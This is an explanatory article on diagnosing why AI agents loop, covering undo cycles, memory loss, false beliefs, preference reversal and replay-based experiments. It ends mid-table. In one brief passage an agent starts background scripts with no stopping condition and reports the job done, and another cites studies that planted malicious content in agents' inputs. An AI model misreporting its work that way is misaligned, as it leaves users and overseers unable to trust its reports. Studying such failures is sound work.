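# Diagnosing why an AI agent loops: preference reversal, memory loss, wrong beliefs about state, and repetitive text generation

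## What an agent loop is and what can cause one

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next call. Agents repair software, fill in web forms and look after servers. A loop is a stretch of a run in which the agent stops making progress and repeats the same action, or makes a change, undoes it and makes it again. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) records an extreme case in which a coding agent tried to replace text in one file 183 times, failed every time, and stopped only when it hit its cost limit.

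An agent that keeps undoing its own work may be changing its mind about what it wants. It may also have lost the record of what it did, be wrong about the state of the files or pages it works on, or be copying text already in its context. These causes need different remedies. For example, a better summary of past work won't help an agent that misreads a web page. Telling the causes apart starts with understanding how an agent produces a single step.

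### One step of an agent

The harness is an ordinary program around the model that builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and decides when to stop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note of the working directory and the user's request. The model receives this prompt as tokens (fragments of text coded as integers) and produces new tokens one after another. If the new tokens form a message to the user, the turn ends. If they form a request for a tool call, such as listing a directory, the harness runs the tool, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again.

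The text that the model receives at a step is its context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) puts the cycle into a formula. At step *t* the model draws an action *a*ₜ on the basis of the context *C*ₜ, the environment returns an observation *o*ₜ, and then

*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ ⊕ (*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

where ⊕ stands for adding the pair to the end of the transcript. Almost every agent framework does this literally. When a call fails, its exact wording therefore stays in the context, with the error message right behind it.

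To write the action, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a decoding rule picks one. The rule's main setting is the temperature *T*, which makes the chance of picking a token proportional to its probability raised to the power 1/*T*. Suppose the agent is filling in a configuration line, and the model gives `true` a probability of 0.6 and `false` 0.4. The agent writes `false` in about four runs out of ten at temperature 1 and about three out of ten at temperature 0.5. It never does at temperature zero, because the rule always picks the most likely token. An agent restarted from the same context can therefore act differently at any temperature above zero, even if its memory, beliefs about the world and aims are unchanged.

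Bolin explains that Codex sends the whole history with each request, so the model has direct access to the past only through its context. The context has a maximum length. Once the history passes a threshold, in a step called compaction, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation. One item in the list is encrypted, so a person who reads the log cannot check everything that was kept. Even a complete context can be out of date. For example, it may include a record of the agent saving a file that another program has since overwritten.

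### Exact repeats

A few lines of code can detect the kind of loop that is easiest to define. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as a looping action if the agent repeats an earlier call with the same arguments and gets back the same observation, byte for byte. Each step has a signature *x*ₜ = (κ(*a*ₜ), *o*ₜ), where *a*ₜ is the call, *o*ₜ is the observation, and κ removes differences in spacing and argument order. The step is a repeat if *x*ₜ = *x*ᵢ for any earlier step *i*.

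In their example, an agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool finds the next unvisited server and another marks a server as visited. The agent searched from row 3, column 0, and the tool returned the server at that position. It later ran the same search twice more and got the same coordinates, because it had not yet marked the server. Neither extra search could have given it new information. It marked the server later in the run.

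A rule based only on the tool call is cruder. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that turns each tool name and its arguments into a fingerprint, keeps the last twenty, and detects a loop within three repetitions. This catches an agent that keeps trying to open a file that does not exist, but it would also catch one that sensibly reruns the same tests after each of three repairs.

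### Undo cycles

Suppose a coding agent has to speed up a web service without breaking its tests. In a configuration file, it switches on a cache, which stores earlier answers so they don't have to be computed again. It runs the tests and gets one failure and a running time. It switches the cache off, runs the tests again, and gets one failure and a slightly different running time. Then it switches the cache back on and the cycle repeats. After eight cycles, it has made sixteen edits and run the tests sixteen times, and the file is the same as when it started.

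This is an undo cycle, a loop in which the agent reverses its own earlier change and then makes it again. Whether the exact-repeat rule catches it depends on incidental details. If the editing tool returns "saved" after every edit, the third edit matches the first and counts as a repeat. If the output includes a timestamp, or if the agent replaces one line the first time and rewrites the whole file the next, the edits do not match. The test runs do not match either, because their running times differ.

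Some harnesses have a separate rule for alternation. OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector*, part of an open platform for coding agents, checks for two action-observation pairs that alternate for six or more cycles. The cache agent repeats a cycle of four steps (on, test, off, test), so it does not match this pattern. The detector also compares the thoughts the agent writes with each call, so rewording the reason is enough to prevent a match.

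A loop is better defined by the environment's states than by the agent's calls. *TIDE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents from their recorded runs, treats a run as a path through those states. A cycle is a stretch of the path that leaves a state and returns to it, and a loop is the same cycle repeated immediately. Taken literally, this definition misses the cache agent's loop. *TIDE* excludes any cycle that contains a smaller one, and an action that changes nothing, such as a test run, counts as a small cycle. A single test run between two edits therefore excludes the larger cycle that contains them.

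A simpler criterion, from *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026), is whether a class or method was present at one point in the run, absent at a later point and present again after that, whatever happened in between. The same test works for a setting that is turned on, off and on again. In the paper's experiment, a simulated user asked coding agents ten times in a row to refactor (improve the structure of) small programs that were already clean. On a set of 50 algorithm exercises, GPT-5.4-mini brought back an average of 1.32 deleted elements per program, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each brought back 0.02. So agents do undo and redo their own work, but here the user asked again before every pass, which an agent could reasonably take to mean that the user was not satisfied with the last version.

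Counts of restored code can also mislead because a line can return without any agent reversing a choice. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) found that about 30% of the lines added during 121 evolutionary searches were byte-identical to lines deleted earlier. In these searches, a selection procedure keeps a population of candidate programs and decides which of them a model will alter next, so the model that restores a line may never have seen the deletion.

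### Repetition that makes sense

Agents often have good reason to repeat an action. An agent waiting for a job has to check whether it is done, and an agent with an unreliable network tool should retry after a timeout. Chen and colleagues do not count a repeated call as a loop if it returns a new answer. For Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model working from compacted histories, about 30% of repeated calls returned something new.

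Polling is harder to judge, because the answer can stay the same for good reason. PraisonAI, an agent framework, has a detector for status checks that make no progress, such as ten checks on a job that all return "pending". By the exact-repeat rule, nine of those checks are looping actions. But if the job takes an hour, repeated checks are reasonable, and a check after ten minutes shows that the job is still pending, which the first check could not have shown. OpenRouter's guide *Doom loop detection* describes a similar safeguard that lets developers relax the response for a tool that they know repeats harmlessly.

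An agent is right to repeat an action when it has reason to expect a different result and a point at which it will give up. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to check its file system for recent changes and to keep checking until nothing had changed. It found one changed file, kept checking at growing intervals for about three minutes, then declared the files stable and stopped. They then asked it to write the time of its last check into a file and to monitor that same file. It started two background scripts, neither with a stopping condition, and reported the job done.

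A single reversal is usually harmless as well. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* describes an agent that edited a file at step 14, saw tests fail, and restored the original at step 17. This is trial and error, but it would become an undo cycle if the agent made the same edit again without having learned anything new. The cache agent has seen the test results under both settings by the end of its first round. If it suspected a flaky test, one that passes or fails by chance, a second or third round might be reasonable, but eight rounds are hard to justify.

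### Four places where a step can go wrong

We can picture each step an agent takes as a chain with four links. The context holds a record of the past, the agent forms a belief about the current state from that record, the belief leads it to prefer one action, and the model and decoding rule then produce the text of an action. A loop can begin at any of these links. It can also begin outside the chain, in a harness that sets no effective limit on turns, time or money, as *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) explains. The chain is a scheme for diagnosis, and we shouldn't expect its links to match four separate parts of the model, which goes from context to token probabilities in a single computation. "Belief" here means what the agent takes the state of its environment to be, as shown by its answers, actions or internal activity, and doesn't imply that the agent has experiences.

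Memory fails in two ways. Compaction may remove the record of an action, or the agent may fail to use a record that is still in its context. Chen and colleagues observed both.

An agent can loop because it has a false belief about its environment. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), which tested an agent on websites and apps, attributes several failures to an agent that "acts correctly given a false belief". On Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, the agent usually completed its order but sometimes carried on afterwards as if it had not yet ordered. Repeating the purchase would be reasonable if the first one had not gone through.

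A lost record often produces a wrong belief, so it makes sense to classify a loop by its earliest fault. If the Fiverr agent no longer had any trace of its order in the context, or had one and ignored it, the fault lies in memory, even though a false belief followed. If it took account of its own click but read an out-of-date page as proof that the order had failed, the fault lies in belief. Shapira and colleagues describe a clear case of a fault in belief. An agent named Flux could see its own earlier messages in a chat channel, each tagged with its user ID, but misread them and concluded that a second copy of itself was writing them.

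Even when an agent's memory, beliefs and choice of action are sound, it can fail to write the action it chose. Language models are prone to surface-form copying, in which a string becomes more probable because it already appears in the context. If the harness keeps a failed call word for word, the model may therefore repeat it, even though the error message after it is a reason to do something else.

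### Preferences and the money pump

The remaining cause is preference. In a preference reversal, the agent chooses A over B and later B over A, although the options, the relevant information and the task are the same. These conditions exclude ordinary reasons for changing a choice. The agent that restored its file after the tests failed had new information, and the agents in Jiang and colleagues' paper had a new request from the user, so neither case is a preference reversal. A cyclic preference involves at least three options, as when the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

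The money pump is a standard argument against cyclic preferences in philosophy and economics. Suppose an agent with the cycle just described holds A and will pay a cent for any swap to something it prefers. A trader offers it C for A and a cent, and it accepts because it prefers C to A. The trader then offers B for C and a cent, then A for B and a cent. The agent accepts both offers and holds A again, three cents poorer, and the trader can start over. The argument assumes that the agent judges each offer by itself. An agent that foresaw the whole series might refuse the first swap.

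An agent in an undo cycle looks much like a victim of this trick, because it spends tokens and time on every switch and ends with the file it started with. The resemblance leads people to suspect incoherent preferences. Such preferences can cause this kind of loss, but the loss alone doesn't show that the agent has them. Someone who returns three times to check that the front door is locked has also spent time and effort to end up where they began, and may simply have forgotten the first two checks. The cache agent has only two settings, so if its preferences are at fault, they must have reversed, unless some third option plays a part.

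### Four stories about the cache

Each of the following would produce the same log of edits and test runs.

The agent's context is short, and compaction repeatedly replaces earlier steps with a summary. The summary records that a test fails and that the cache may be responsible, but omits that the agent has tried both settings. After each compaction, the agent opens the file, finds one setting and tries the other.

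Alternatively, the record may be complete but the agent wrong about the service. The service reads its configuration file only when it starts, and nobody has restarted it, so all sixteen test runs took place with the cache off. Running times vary by chance, so the setting that appears faster changes from round to round. The agent's goal is always a fast service, but it believes it is measuring the effect of the cache, so it switches to whichever setting last came out ahead.

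In a third version, the only one that involves a preference reversal, the agent remembers everything and has the facts right. The cache makes the service faster but sometimes shows users old data. The agent puts speed first and switches the cache on. A few steps later it puts fresh data first and switches the cache off, though it has learned nothing new and its task hasn't changed.

In the last case, repetitive text generation, the agent's first two rounds were a fair comparison, and it would now name the same setting every time if asked which to keep. But its context has filled up with the sequence "on, test, off, test". The most likely continuation of that text is another round, so the agent's next edit repeats the pattern.

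## Why a transcript alone does not show the cause

All four versions of the cache agent produce the same log, so the log alone cannot show that the agent's preferences are cyclic. People who suspect incoherent preferences usually infer them from the loop, since an agent with cyclic preferences can loop. This inference is invalid because other faults can cause the same loop. Inferring a preference reversal between two settings from the log is invalid for the same reason.

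The log is evidence for a reversal only if a reversal would produce it more often than the other causes would. By Bayes' rule,

P(reversal | log) / P(memory loss | log) = [P(log | reversal) / P(log | memory loss)] × [P(reversal) / P(memory loss)]

If both causes produce this log equally often, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the log does not change the odds. An engineer who thought memory loss was five times as likely as a reversal before reading the log should still think so afterward.

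The table breaks the four agents into their parts.

| Agent | Record in its context | Belief | Preference | How it picks an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetful | A summary that omits earlier trials | It has tried only one setting | A fast service | Takes the best action, given its beliefs |
| Mistaken | Complete | Each test measured the setting in the file | A fast service | Takes the best action, given its beliefs |
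| Wavering | Complete | Correct | Speed, then fresh data, then speed again | Takes the best action, given its beliefs |
| Copying | Complete | Correct | A fast service | Continues the pattern in the text |

A transcript also contains the reasons the agent writes before each call, but "I'll try the other setting" would fit every row. A complete copy of every context would help more. If it shows that the harness never compacted anything, that rules out the forgetful agent, but an agent that ignored a record in its context could have produced the same transcript. A failure label assigned from the transcript alone is therefore partly a guess.

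### One choice, many explanations

An action depends on what the agent believes, what it prefers and how it turns the two into a choice. A standard formula from economics and psychology makes this explicit. Suppose the agent gives probability *p* to the cache working properly. A working cache brings a benefit *g*, a broken one does damage *l*, and leaving it off is worth zero. If the agent chooses in proportion to the exponential of expected value, then

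ln [P(on) / P(off)] = α [*p g* − (1 − *p*) *l*]

where α measures how reliably it takes the better option. At α = 0 it chooses at random, and at very high values it almost always picks the better one.

Suppose the agent switches the cache on 73% of the time, which makes the left-hand side about 1. An agent with α = 1, *p* = 1/2, *g* = 4 and *l* = 2 would do that. So would one that is more confident in the cache (*p* = 3/4) but gains less from it (*g* = 2), with the same α and *l*. A steadier agent with α = 2, *p* = 1/2, *g* = 3 and *l* = 2 would too. If the rate then falls to 27%, the cause for the more confident agent could be a change of belief, with *p* dropping to 1/4 while *g* and *l* stay the same. It could equally be a change of preference, with *g* dropping to 1 and *l* rising to 7 while *p* stays the same.

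Reading more of the same log doesn't help if two hypotheses predict exactly the same records but call for different answers. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves this for any archive that an observer only reads. A procedure that sees only the records gives each answer with the same probability under both hypotheses. Its chances of being right under each therefore add up to at most one, so it is wrong at least half the time under at least one of them. Eighty rounds of the cache loop are then no more useful than eight. An experimenter can, however, try to create conditions in which the predictions differ.

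Outside knowledge can settle either what an agent wants or what it believes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win. Given that goal and some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, researchers could infer from their serves how they thought serve direction affected their chances. Conversely, someone who assumes that people's beliefs are correct can infer what they want. With neither assumption, a perfect fit is little evidence of the cause, because setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it reproduces any behaviour. For the cache agent, this amounts to saying that it flips the setting because it likes to.

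Some ambiguity remains even when the observer knows how the agent plans and how its actions change the world. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the classic result. Behaviour is the same under a reward *r* and under

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + β E[Φ(*s*′)] − Φ(*s*)

where *s* is the current state, *s*′ the next one, β the weight on the future and Φ any bounded function of the state. This ambiguity is fairly harmless for loops. If the agent does not discount the future (β = 1), the added terms cancel over any path that ends where it began, so they can't turn a pointless round trip into a profitable one. The serious trouble comes from not knowing the agent's beliefs or how it chooses.

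### Inferring preferences from a walk to lunch

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that treats all of these as unknown at once. It describes an agent by

θ = (*p*(*s*), *U*, *Y*, *k*, α)

Here *p*(*s*) is the agent's prior belief about the world, *U* is its utility function (how much it values each outcome), and α sets the noise in its choices, as above. The number *k* sets how steeply the agent discounts the future, so a reward *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. *Y* is the agent's type. The agent may not discount, may discount and foresee how discounting will affect its later choices (Sophisticated), or may discount without foreseeing this (Naive).

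This kind of discounting can reverse an agent's choice even though *U* stays fixed. With *k* = 1 and one-day steps, an agent prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when day 30 comes, it takes the $100 rather than wait another day for the $110.

The model applies Bayes' rule to a range of possible agents to infer which best explain an observed series of actions. The agents move on a small grid with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice takes the shortest path towards the cafe but turns off into the donut branch beside it. The other branch is slightly closer to her starting point, so simply wanting donuts does not easily explain her route. The model infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is Naive, meaning that she values the cafe somewhat more but gives in when the donuts are near. Beth reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids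 the nearby donut branch, as a Sophisticated agent that foresaw the temptation would.

Evans and colleagues then suppose that the noodle shop is closed, without specifying whether Beth knows. She may now have set out for noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the cafe. If she firmly believed the shop was open, her path is most likely if she also valued noodles highly. If she didn't believe it, the path is equally likely however much she likes noodles. So an observer can't tell how much she likes noodles without knowing what she believed about the shop. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain walks like these without telling them what the walker knew, both the people and the model favoured explanations based on false beliefs or simple preferences over ones based on temptation.

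In the last case, the same agent makes three trips. It eats at the donut store twice and at the cafe once, reaching the cafe by Beth's long route. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe, because the detour looks like an effort to avoid temptation. A version without this kind of discounting infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the cafe trip as noise. Of 50 people shown the same trips, 54% thought the agent preferred the cafe.

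Neither number is strong evidence about what this agent wants. The model's 0.59 rises if one assumes in advance that very noisy choices are less likely, and the margin of error on the human figure (seven points) includes an even split. The walker is also hypothetical, so neither number can be checked against real preferences. But the case shows that, under a reasonable model, the option an agent chooses less often can be the one it more likely prefers, so how often an agent picks each setting is a poor guide to which one it prefers.

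Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) apply the approach to language models in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They had language models play three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good. They estimated each player's preferences together with its discounting, its tendency to plan only one step ahead, its tendency to repeat its previous action, and its rate of random lapses. They warn that without the extra terms, an analyst may mistake reasoning errors for preferences. Their full model predicted unseen choices better than versions that assumed optimal planning, which supports using it for forecasting but doesn't guarantee that it has found the right preferences. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a model could predict every cigarette smoked by someone who wants to quit and still be wrong about what that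 person values.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

Picking the simplest explanation that fits, as people usually do, doesn't recover an agent's preferences, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy, a rule for what the agent does in every situation. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits an agent with policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

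Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the policy π. Their constructions give several strange explanations that fit the cache agent's behavior perfectly. The agent may have no preferences and simply be built to alternate. It may be rational at every moment and get a reward of 1 for whichever switch it makes. Or it may dislike every switch it makes and always choose what it likes least.

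Preferring simpler pairs does not eliminate these. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy, because a very short program can turn the pair into the policy by applying the planner to the reward. The strange pairs are close to this minimum, because a few more lines can turn the policy into any of them. Reversing all the signs also adds almost no length, so an agent that wants *R* and pursues it fairly well is about as simple as one that wants the exact opposite and pursues it correspondingly badly. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether the cache agent wants a fast service or a slow one.

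Program length depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages in which these conversions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account is more complex than the strange ones, and they support this by pointing to how hard it is to write down human biases. Their conjecture may be less true of a language model with a clearly stated task.

The theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy, so restarting an agent under altered conditions, which reveals more of its policy, doesn't by itself reveal its preferences. Inferring preferences also requires what the paper calls normative assumptions, which concern what the agent is likely to want or what counts as a sensible choice. For a looping agent, these assumptions can be modest. An engineer might assume that an agent told to speed up a service wants it faster, and that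 restoring a lost line of its record informs the agent without changing what it wants. An experiment can establish whether the restored line stops the loop, and it needs no assumptions about preferences because the result is a fact about the policy.

### Forgetting and overlooking

An agent's choices can change while its tastes stay the same. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver in a bar planning his trip home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area worth 0 to him, the second leads home, which is worth 4, and driving past both leads to a motel worth 1. The exits look alike, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one. If he has to follow a single rule at both exits, he should keep driving and take the motel, because a rule of exiting would take him off at the first exit. But when he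 reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, more than the motel. He now wants to abandon his plan, though his tastes are the same and he always knew he would reach an exit.

The conflict remains even if he can randomise. His best advance plan is to leave with probability 1/3 at each exit, which is worth 4/3 on average. But once he is at an exit, he thinks there is a 0.6 chance that it is the first, and by the same reasoning as before, he does best to leave with probability 2/3.

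Aumann, Hart and Perry dispute this analysis in *The Absent-Minded Driver*. They argue that a driver at one exit controls only what he does there and must take his behaviour at the other exit as given, so the original plan remains optimal and there is no inconsistency. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* that this assumption is possible, but they see no compelling reason to treat it as the only one.

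*The Forgetful Passenger*, a short note by the same three critics, gives a simpler example that avoids the dispute. A traveller can buy $30 lottery tickets that each pay $100 if they win. At the start, a ticket has a 1/4 chance of winning, so it is worth $25 and he declines. He later gets the same offer at a place X and, half the time, again at a place Y, where the chance of winning has risen to 1/2. He can't tell X from Y, and buying at both gains him $5 on average, so he buys whenever he gets the offer. An observer would see him refuse a ticket at the start and then buy one at X with the same price and odds. If he knew where he was, he would buy only at Y.

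Piccione and Rubinstein forbid their driver any outside aid to memory, such as marking off exits on a card. An agent that can write to a file has such an aid, but it may fail to write the note or to read it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how well an agent pursues a goal. When agents could see only part of a grid, even frontier models needlessly retraced their paths, which made poor ability hard to tell apart from weak pursuit of the goal. The researchers therefore showed their agent the whole grid, so that it didn't have to remember what was out of view. They also stopped each run at one and a half times the length of the shortest route, to filter out runs in which the agent was stuck going back and forth.

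Limited attention can produce a full cycle. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, consider someone who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and who chooses A when all three are available. At least two stable rankings explain this, provided that the person sometimes overlooks an option:

| Options | Choice | If the ranking is C, A, B | If the ranking is A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
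| A and B | A | Notices both | Notices both |
| B and C | B | Overlooks C | Notices both |
| A and C | C | Notices both | Overlooks A |
| A, B and C | A | Overlooks C | Notices all three |

Without an assumption about what a person notices, any ranking could fit any choices. Masatlioglu and colleagues assume only that removing an option the person hasn't noticed doesn't change which others the person notices. Suppose someone chooses A from A, B and C, but chooses C when B is removed. They must have noticed B and passed it over for A, so A ranks above B, but C could still rank anywhere. Changing the set of options has recovered part of the ranking, and you could run the same test on a coding agent choosing among three libraries.

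### If preferences are only patterns of choice

An economist who accepts revealed preference theory might object that this search for a hidden cause is misguided. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), which argues against the theory, summarises it as the view that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choice behaviour. On that view, an agent that keeps paying to return to where it started has incoherent preferences whether it forgot, misread a page or copied its own text, and a trader can profit from it in each case.

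In *In defence of revealed preference theory*, Thoma (2020) treats preference as behavioural but accepts that an agent's beliefs can help to define the options it is choosing between. If the forgetful cache agent's options are described by its beliefs, it makes the same choice in every round and never reverses. After each compaction, as far as it can tell, it is choosing between a setting that it has tested and one that it hasn't, and each time it tries the untested one.

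The cause also determines which repair works. A fuller summary should stop the forgetful agent from looping, and restarting the service so that it reads the new setting should do the same for the mistaken one. Neither would help an agent that prioritizes speed at one step and fresh data at the next.

The cause also affects where the problem will recur. An agent that wavers between speed and fresh data may do so on any task where the two conflict, even a short one. The forgetful agent should have trouble only in runs long enough to trigger compaction, whatever the task. Whether a preference carries over to other tasks has to be measured in each case. Abels and colleagues found that a model fitted to choices in one game helped predict choices in the others, but preferences measured with standard economic tests didn't consistently do so.

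Piccione and Rubinstein describe a kind of money pump that works on an agent whose preferences never change. A coin flip sends the agent down either a short path, where it makes one decision, or a long path, where it makes two. It can't tell the three decisions apart. At each one, someone offers a bet that pays $1.10 on the short path and loses $1 on the long one. If the agent gives the short path a probability of 1/2, it values each bet at five cents and accepts. But on the long path it accepts twice and loses $2, so it loses 45 cents on average across the two paths. If it could tell whether it had already bet, it would turn down the second offer and earn five cents on average.

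A lapse of attention can also produce the same transcript as cyclic preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but, when offered C, overlooks the A it already holds. A trader can move it from A to C, then to B, and back to A, charging a fee for each swap. Reminding the agent that it holds A would prevent the first swap. An agent that has cyclic preferences and judges each offer by itself would keep paying however often it was reminded.

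The objection is partly right. The losses are real whatever causes them, and an outsider who can't restore the record has to deal with the model and its harness as a single system. A trader who can wait for each compaction before making the next offer may be able to exploit a forgetful agent as easily as an incoherent one, and a customer who pays for the wasted steps can fairly call the whole system incoherent. The objection also limits how much proof anyone can demand. Suppose an agent has its full record, is right about the facts and has no repeated text to copy, yet keeps switching between the same two options more than chance would explain. Calling that a preference reversal would not require finding some further inner state.

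## Rerunning the agent from the point before the loop

The four cache agents produce the same log, but they should respond differently to the same repair. To test for memory loss, for example, an engineer can restore the agent to its state before the loop, add a note that it has already tried both settings, and let it continue. The engineer reruns the agent many times with the note and many times without it, then compares how often the loop returns.

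Most published explanations of agent failures come from a person or a language model reading the finished transcript and naming the cause or the step at fault, which takes less work than rerunning the agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that such labels can't separate what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. Their example is a set of safety tests that planted malicious content in agents' inputs. The content arrived in responses from online services in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but also in 84.6% of all the tests, so the high share of successes doesn't show that this channel is especially dangerous. After adjustment for the kind of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, the odds ratio for the channel was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data can't show whether the channel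 matters.

Labels that name a single step have a similar weakness. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tried a rule that always picks the last step, whatever happened in the run. It matched the labels 67% to 96% of the time, but did little better than chance on failures where a replay could confirm the decisive step, which they define as the step after which the agent can no longer reach its goal. In their own collection, a replay could confirm such a step for only 66 of 596 failures, and most of their agents had given up while they could still reach the goal. The cache agent's loop has no decisive step either, because the agent could stop and report its results after any round.

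### Rule out a loop in the harness

Before restarting the agent, an engineer should check whether the harness is causing the repetition. *When Agents Do Not Stop* reports a scan of 6,549 Python agent projects for feedback paths that can keep calling a model or a tool with no effective limit. The scanner flagged 74, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The most common patterns were unlimited retries (17 cases), unlimited tool-call loops (16) and conversations between agents with no cap on turns (14).

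One confirmed case is a planner in a project called LiteRAG. Its code asks the model for a plan, discards any parsing error and asks again until a plan passes. If the model keeps returning malformed plans, the requests never end, even though the model's output doesn't call for a repeat. The sign of such a loop is a repeated request that the code sends without a tool call from the model.

A limit helps only if it covers the whole repeated path. A cap on turns inside a nested agent doesn't stop an outer loop from repeatedly launching that agent. A rule that stops the run once the model requests no more tools is not a firm limit, because when it applies depends on the model's output.

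A missing limit explains why a loop can go on indefinitely, but often not why it started. In an ordinary tool loop, the model still has to request the same call each time, which needs a separate explanation. The scan also doesn't cover agents that stall in ways the source code doesn't reveal, so a clean result doesn't rule out any of the four explanations about the cache.

A harness can also cause a loop by damaging the context. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from spring 2026 in its coding agent. A change was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed that it forgot things and repeated itself. Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause,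 partly because two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. Engineers should therefore save the exact input the model received at every step, since the conversation on the screen may include text that the harness had already removed from that input.

### Choose where to restart

Restarting the task from the beginning is a poor test because the agent may never reach the loop. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failed runs in which several agents cooperated on web tasks. Full reruns reproduced the same failure 68.0% of the time. Replaying the recorded steps up to the fault and letting the system continue from there reproduced it 80.8% of the time. The advantage over full reruns was about 10 percentage points when the replay covered two or three steps, and about 26 when it covered nine or more.

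Rerunning the whole task can also change the outcome by chance, from success to failure or from failure to success. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of them failed at least once, even at temperature zero. If a loop disappears after an engineer edits the prompt and restarts the whole task, the edit may not be the cause.

For exact repeats, the restart point is just before the first looping action, as marked by Chen and colleagues' rule. For an undo cycle, the restart point is just before the agent first returns, without having learned anything new, to a state it has already tried and left. The cache agent reaches that point at its third edit, when it switches the cache back on. A later point is also worth saving, because the agent may have a good reason for a second round, compaction may not have happened yet, and a pattern in the text needs a few rounds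 to build up.

Comparing several restart points can make an early step appear to matter even if it had nothing to do with the failure, because redoing that step means redoing every later step too. Shah (2026) describes this problem in *Causal Agent Replay* and suggests looking for the latest step at which a fresh choice still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. So far, Shah has checked this method only on artificial examples with known answers.

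The engineer also has to decide in advance what counts as looping. For the cache agent, a continuation could count as looping if the agent changes the setting again within ten steps. A program can apply that rule, so the result doesn't depend on the judgement of someone reading transcripts.

### Save and restore the state

A frozen state has to include the files, databases and services that the agent works on, the context as the model received it, and the internal state of the running programs, such as their position in a sequence of random numbers. The programs' internal state is easy to forget, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured what happens when it is missing.

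Their experiment used a fixed script in place of a language model, and its simulated tools failed at random in either 5% or 20% of calls. They saved 24 states, restored five copies of each, and compared the copies with one another and with the live run. The copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but differed from the live run in 9 states at the 5% failure rate and in 20 at the 20% rate.

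A program draws its random numbers in order from a long sequence, which is fixed by a starting value called the seed. The live run had used part of its sequence by the time of the snapshot, but each restored copy started again from the beginning. As a result, all five copies had the same tool failures, which differed from the live run's. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored the position in the sequence, the restored runs matched the live run in every state.

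At least one unedited copy therefore has to match either the original run or a separate run that repeats the same steps with the same seed. Comparing copies only with one another isn't enough, and neither is comparing final results. In this experiment the final grade never differed, because the script retried each failed call until it worked. The experiment involved no model, so it can't show how much such mismatches would change an agent's behaviour, but they could plausibly matter to the cache agent, which reacts to each test result.

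Restoration also failed in a second environment, where Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into place. The copied files had no effect because the program was still using a database held in memory, and it reported no error.

An engineer who can't take snapshots can rebuild a state from the log. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a benchmark for diagnoses of failed runs, re-executes every recorded action and checks that each result matches the original byte for byte. Luan and colleagues restart the system but answer its model and tool calls from the recording until it reaches the chosen point. They abort if any request differs from the recorded one.

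The outside world may still have changed since the original run. In one replay, Wikipedia refused a request it had answered the first time. Tools that send emails or move money need simulated versions, or each rerun will repeat the real action.

### Change one thing

The experimenter keeps the world fixed and edits what the agent can see of its past. Pakhomov and Nijkamp name four kinds of edit, and the table shows each one applied to the cache agent.

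| Edit | Example for the cache agent | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired history | Put back the missing line about the earlier tests | Did a gap or error in the record sustain the loop? |
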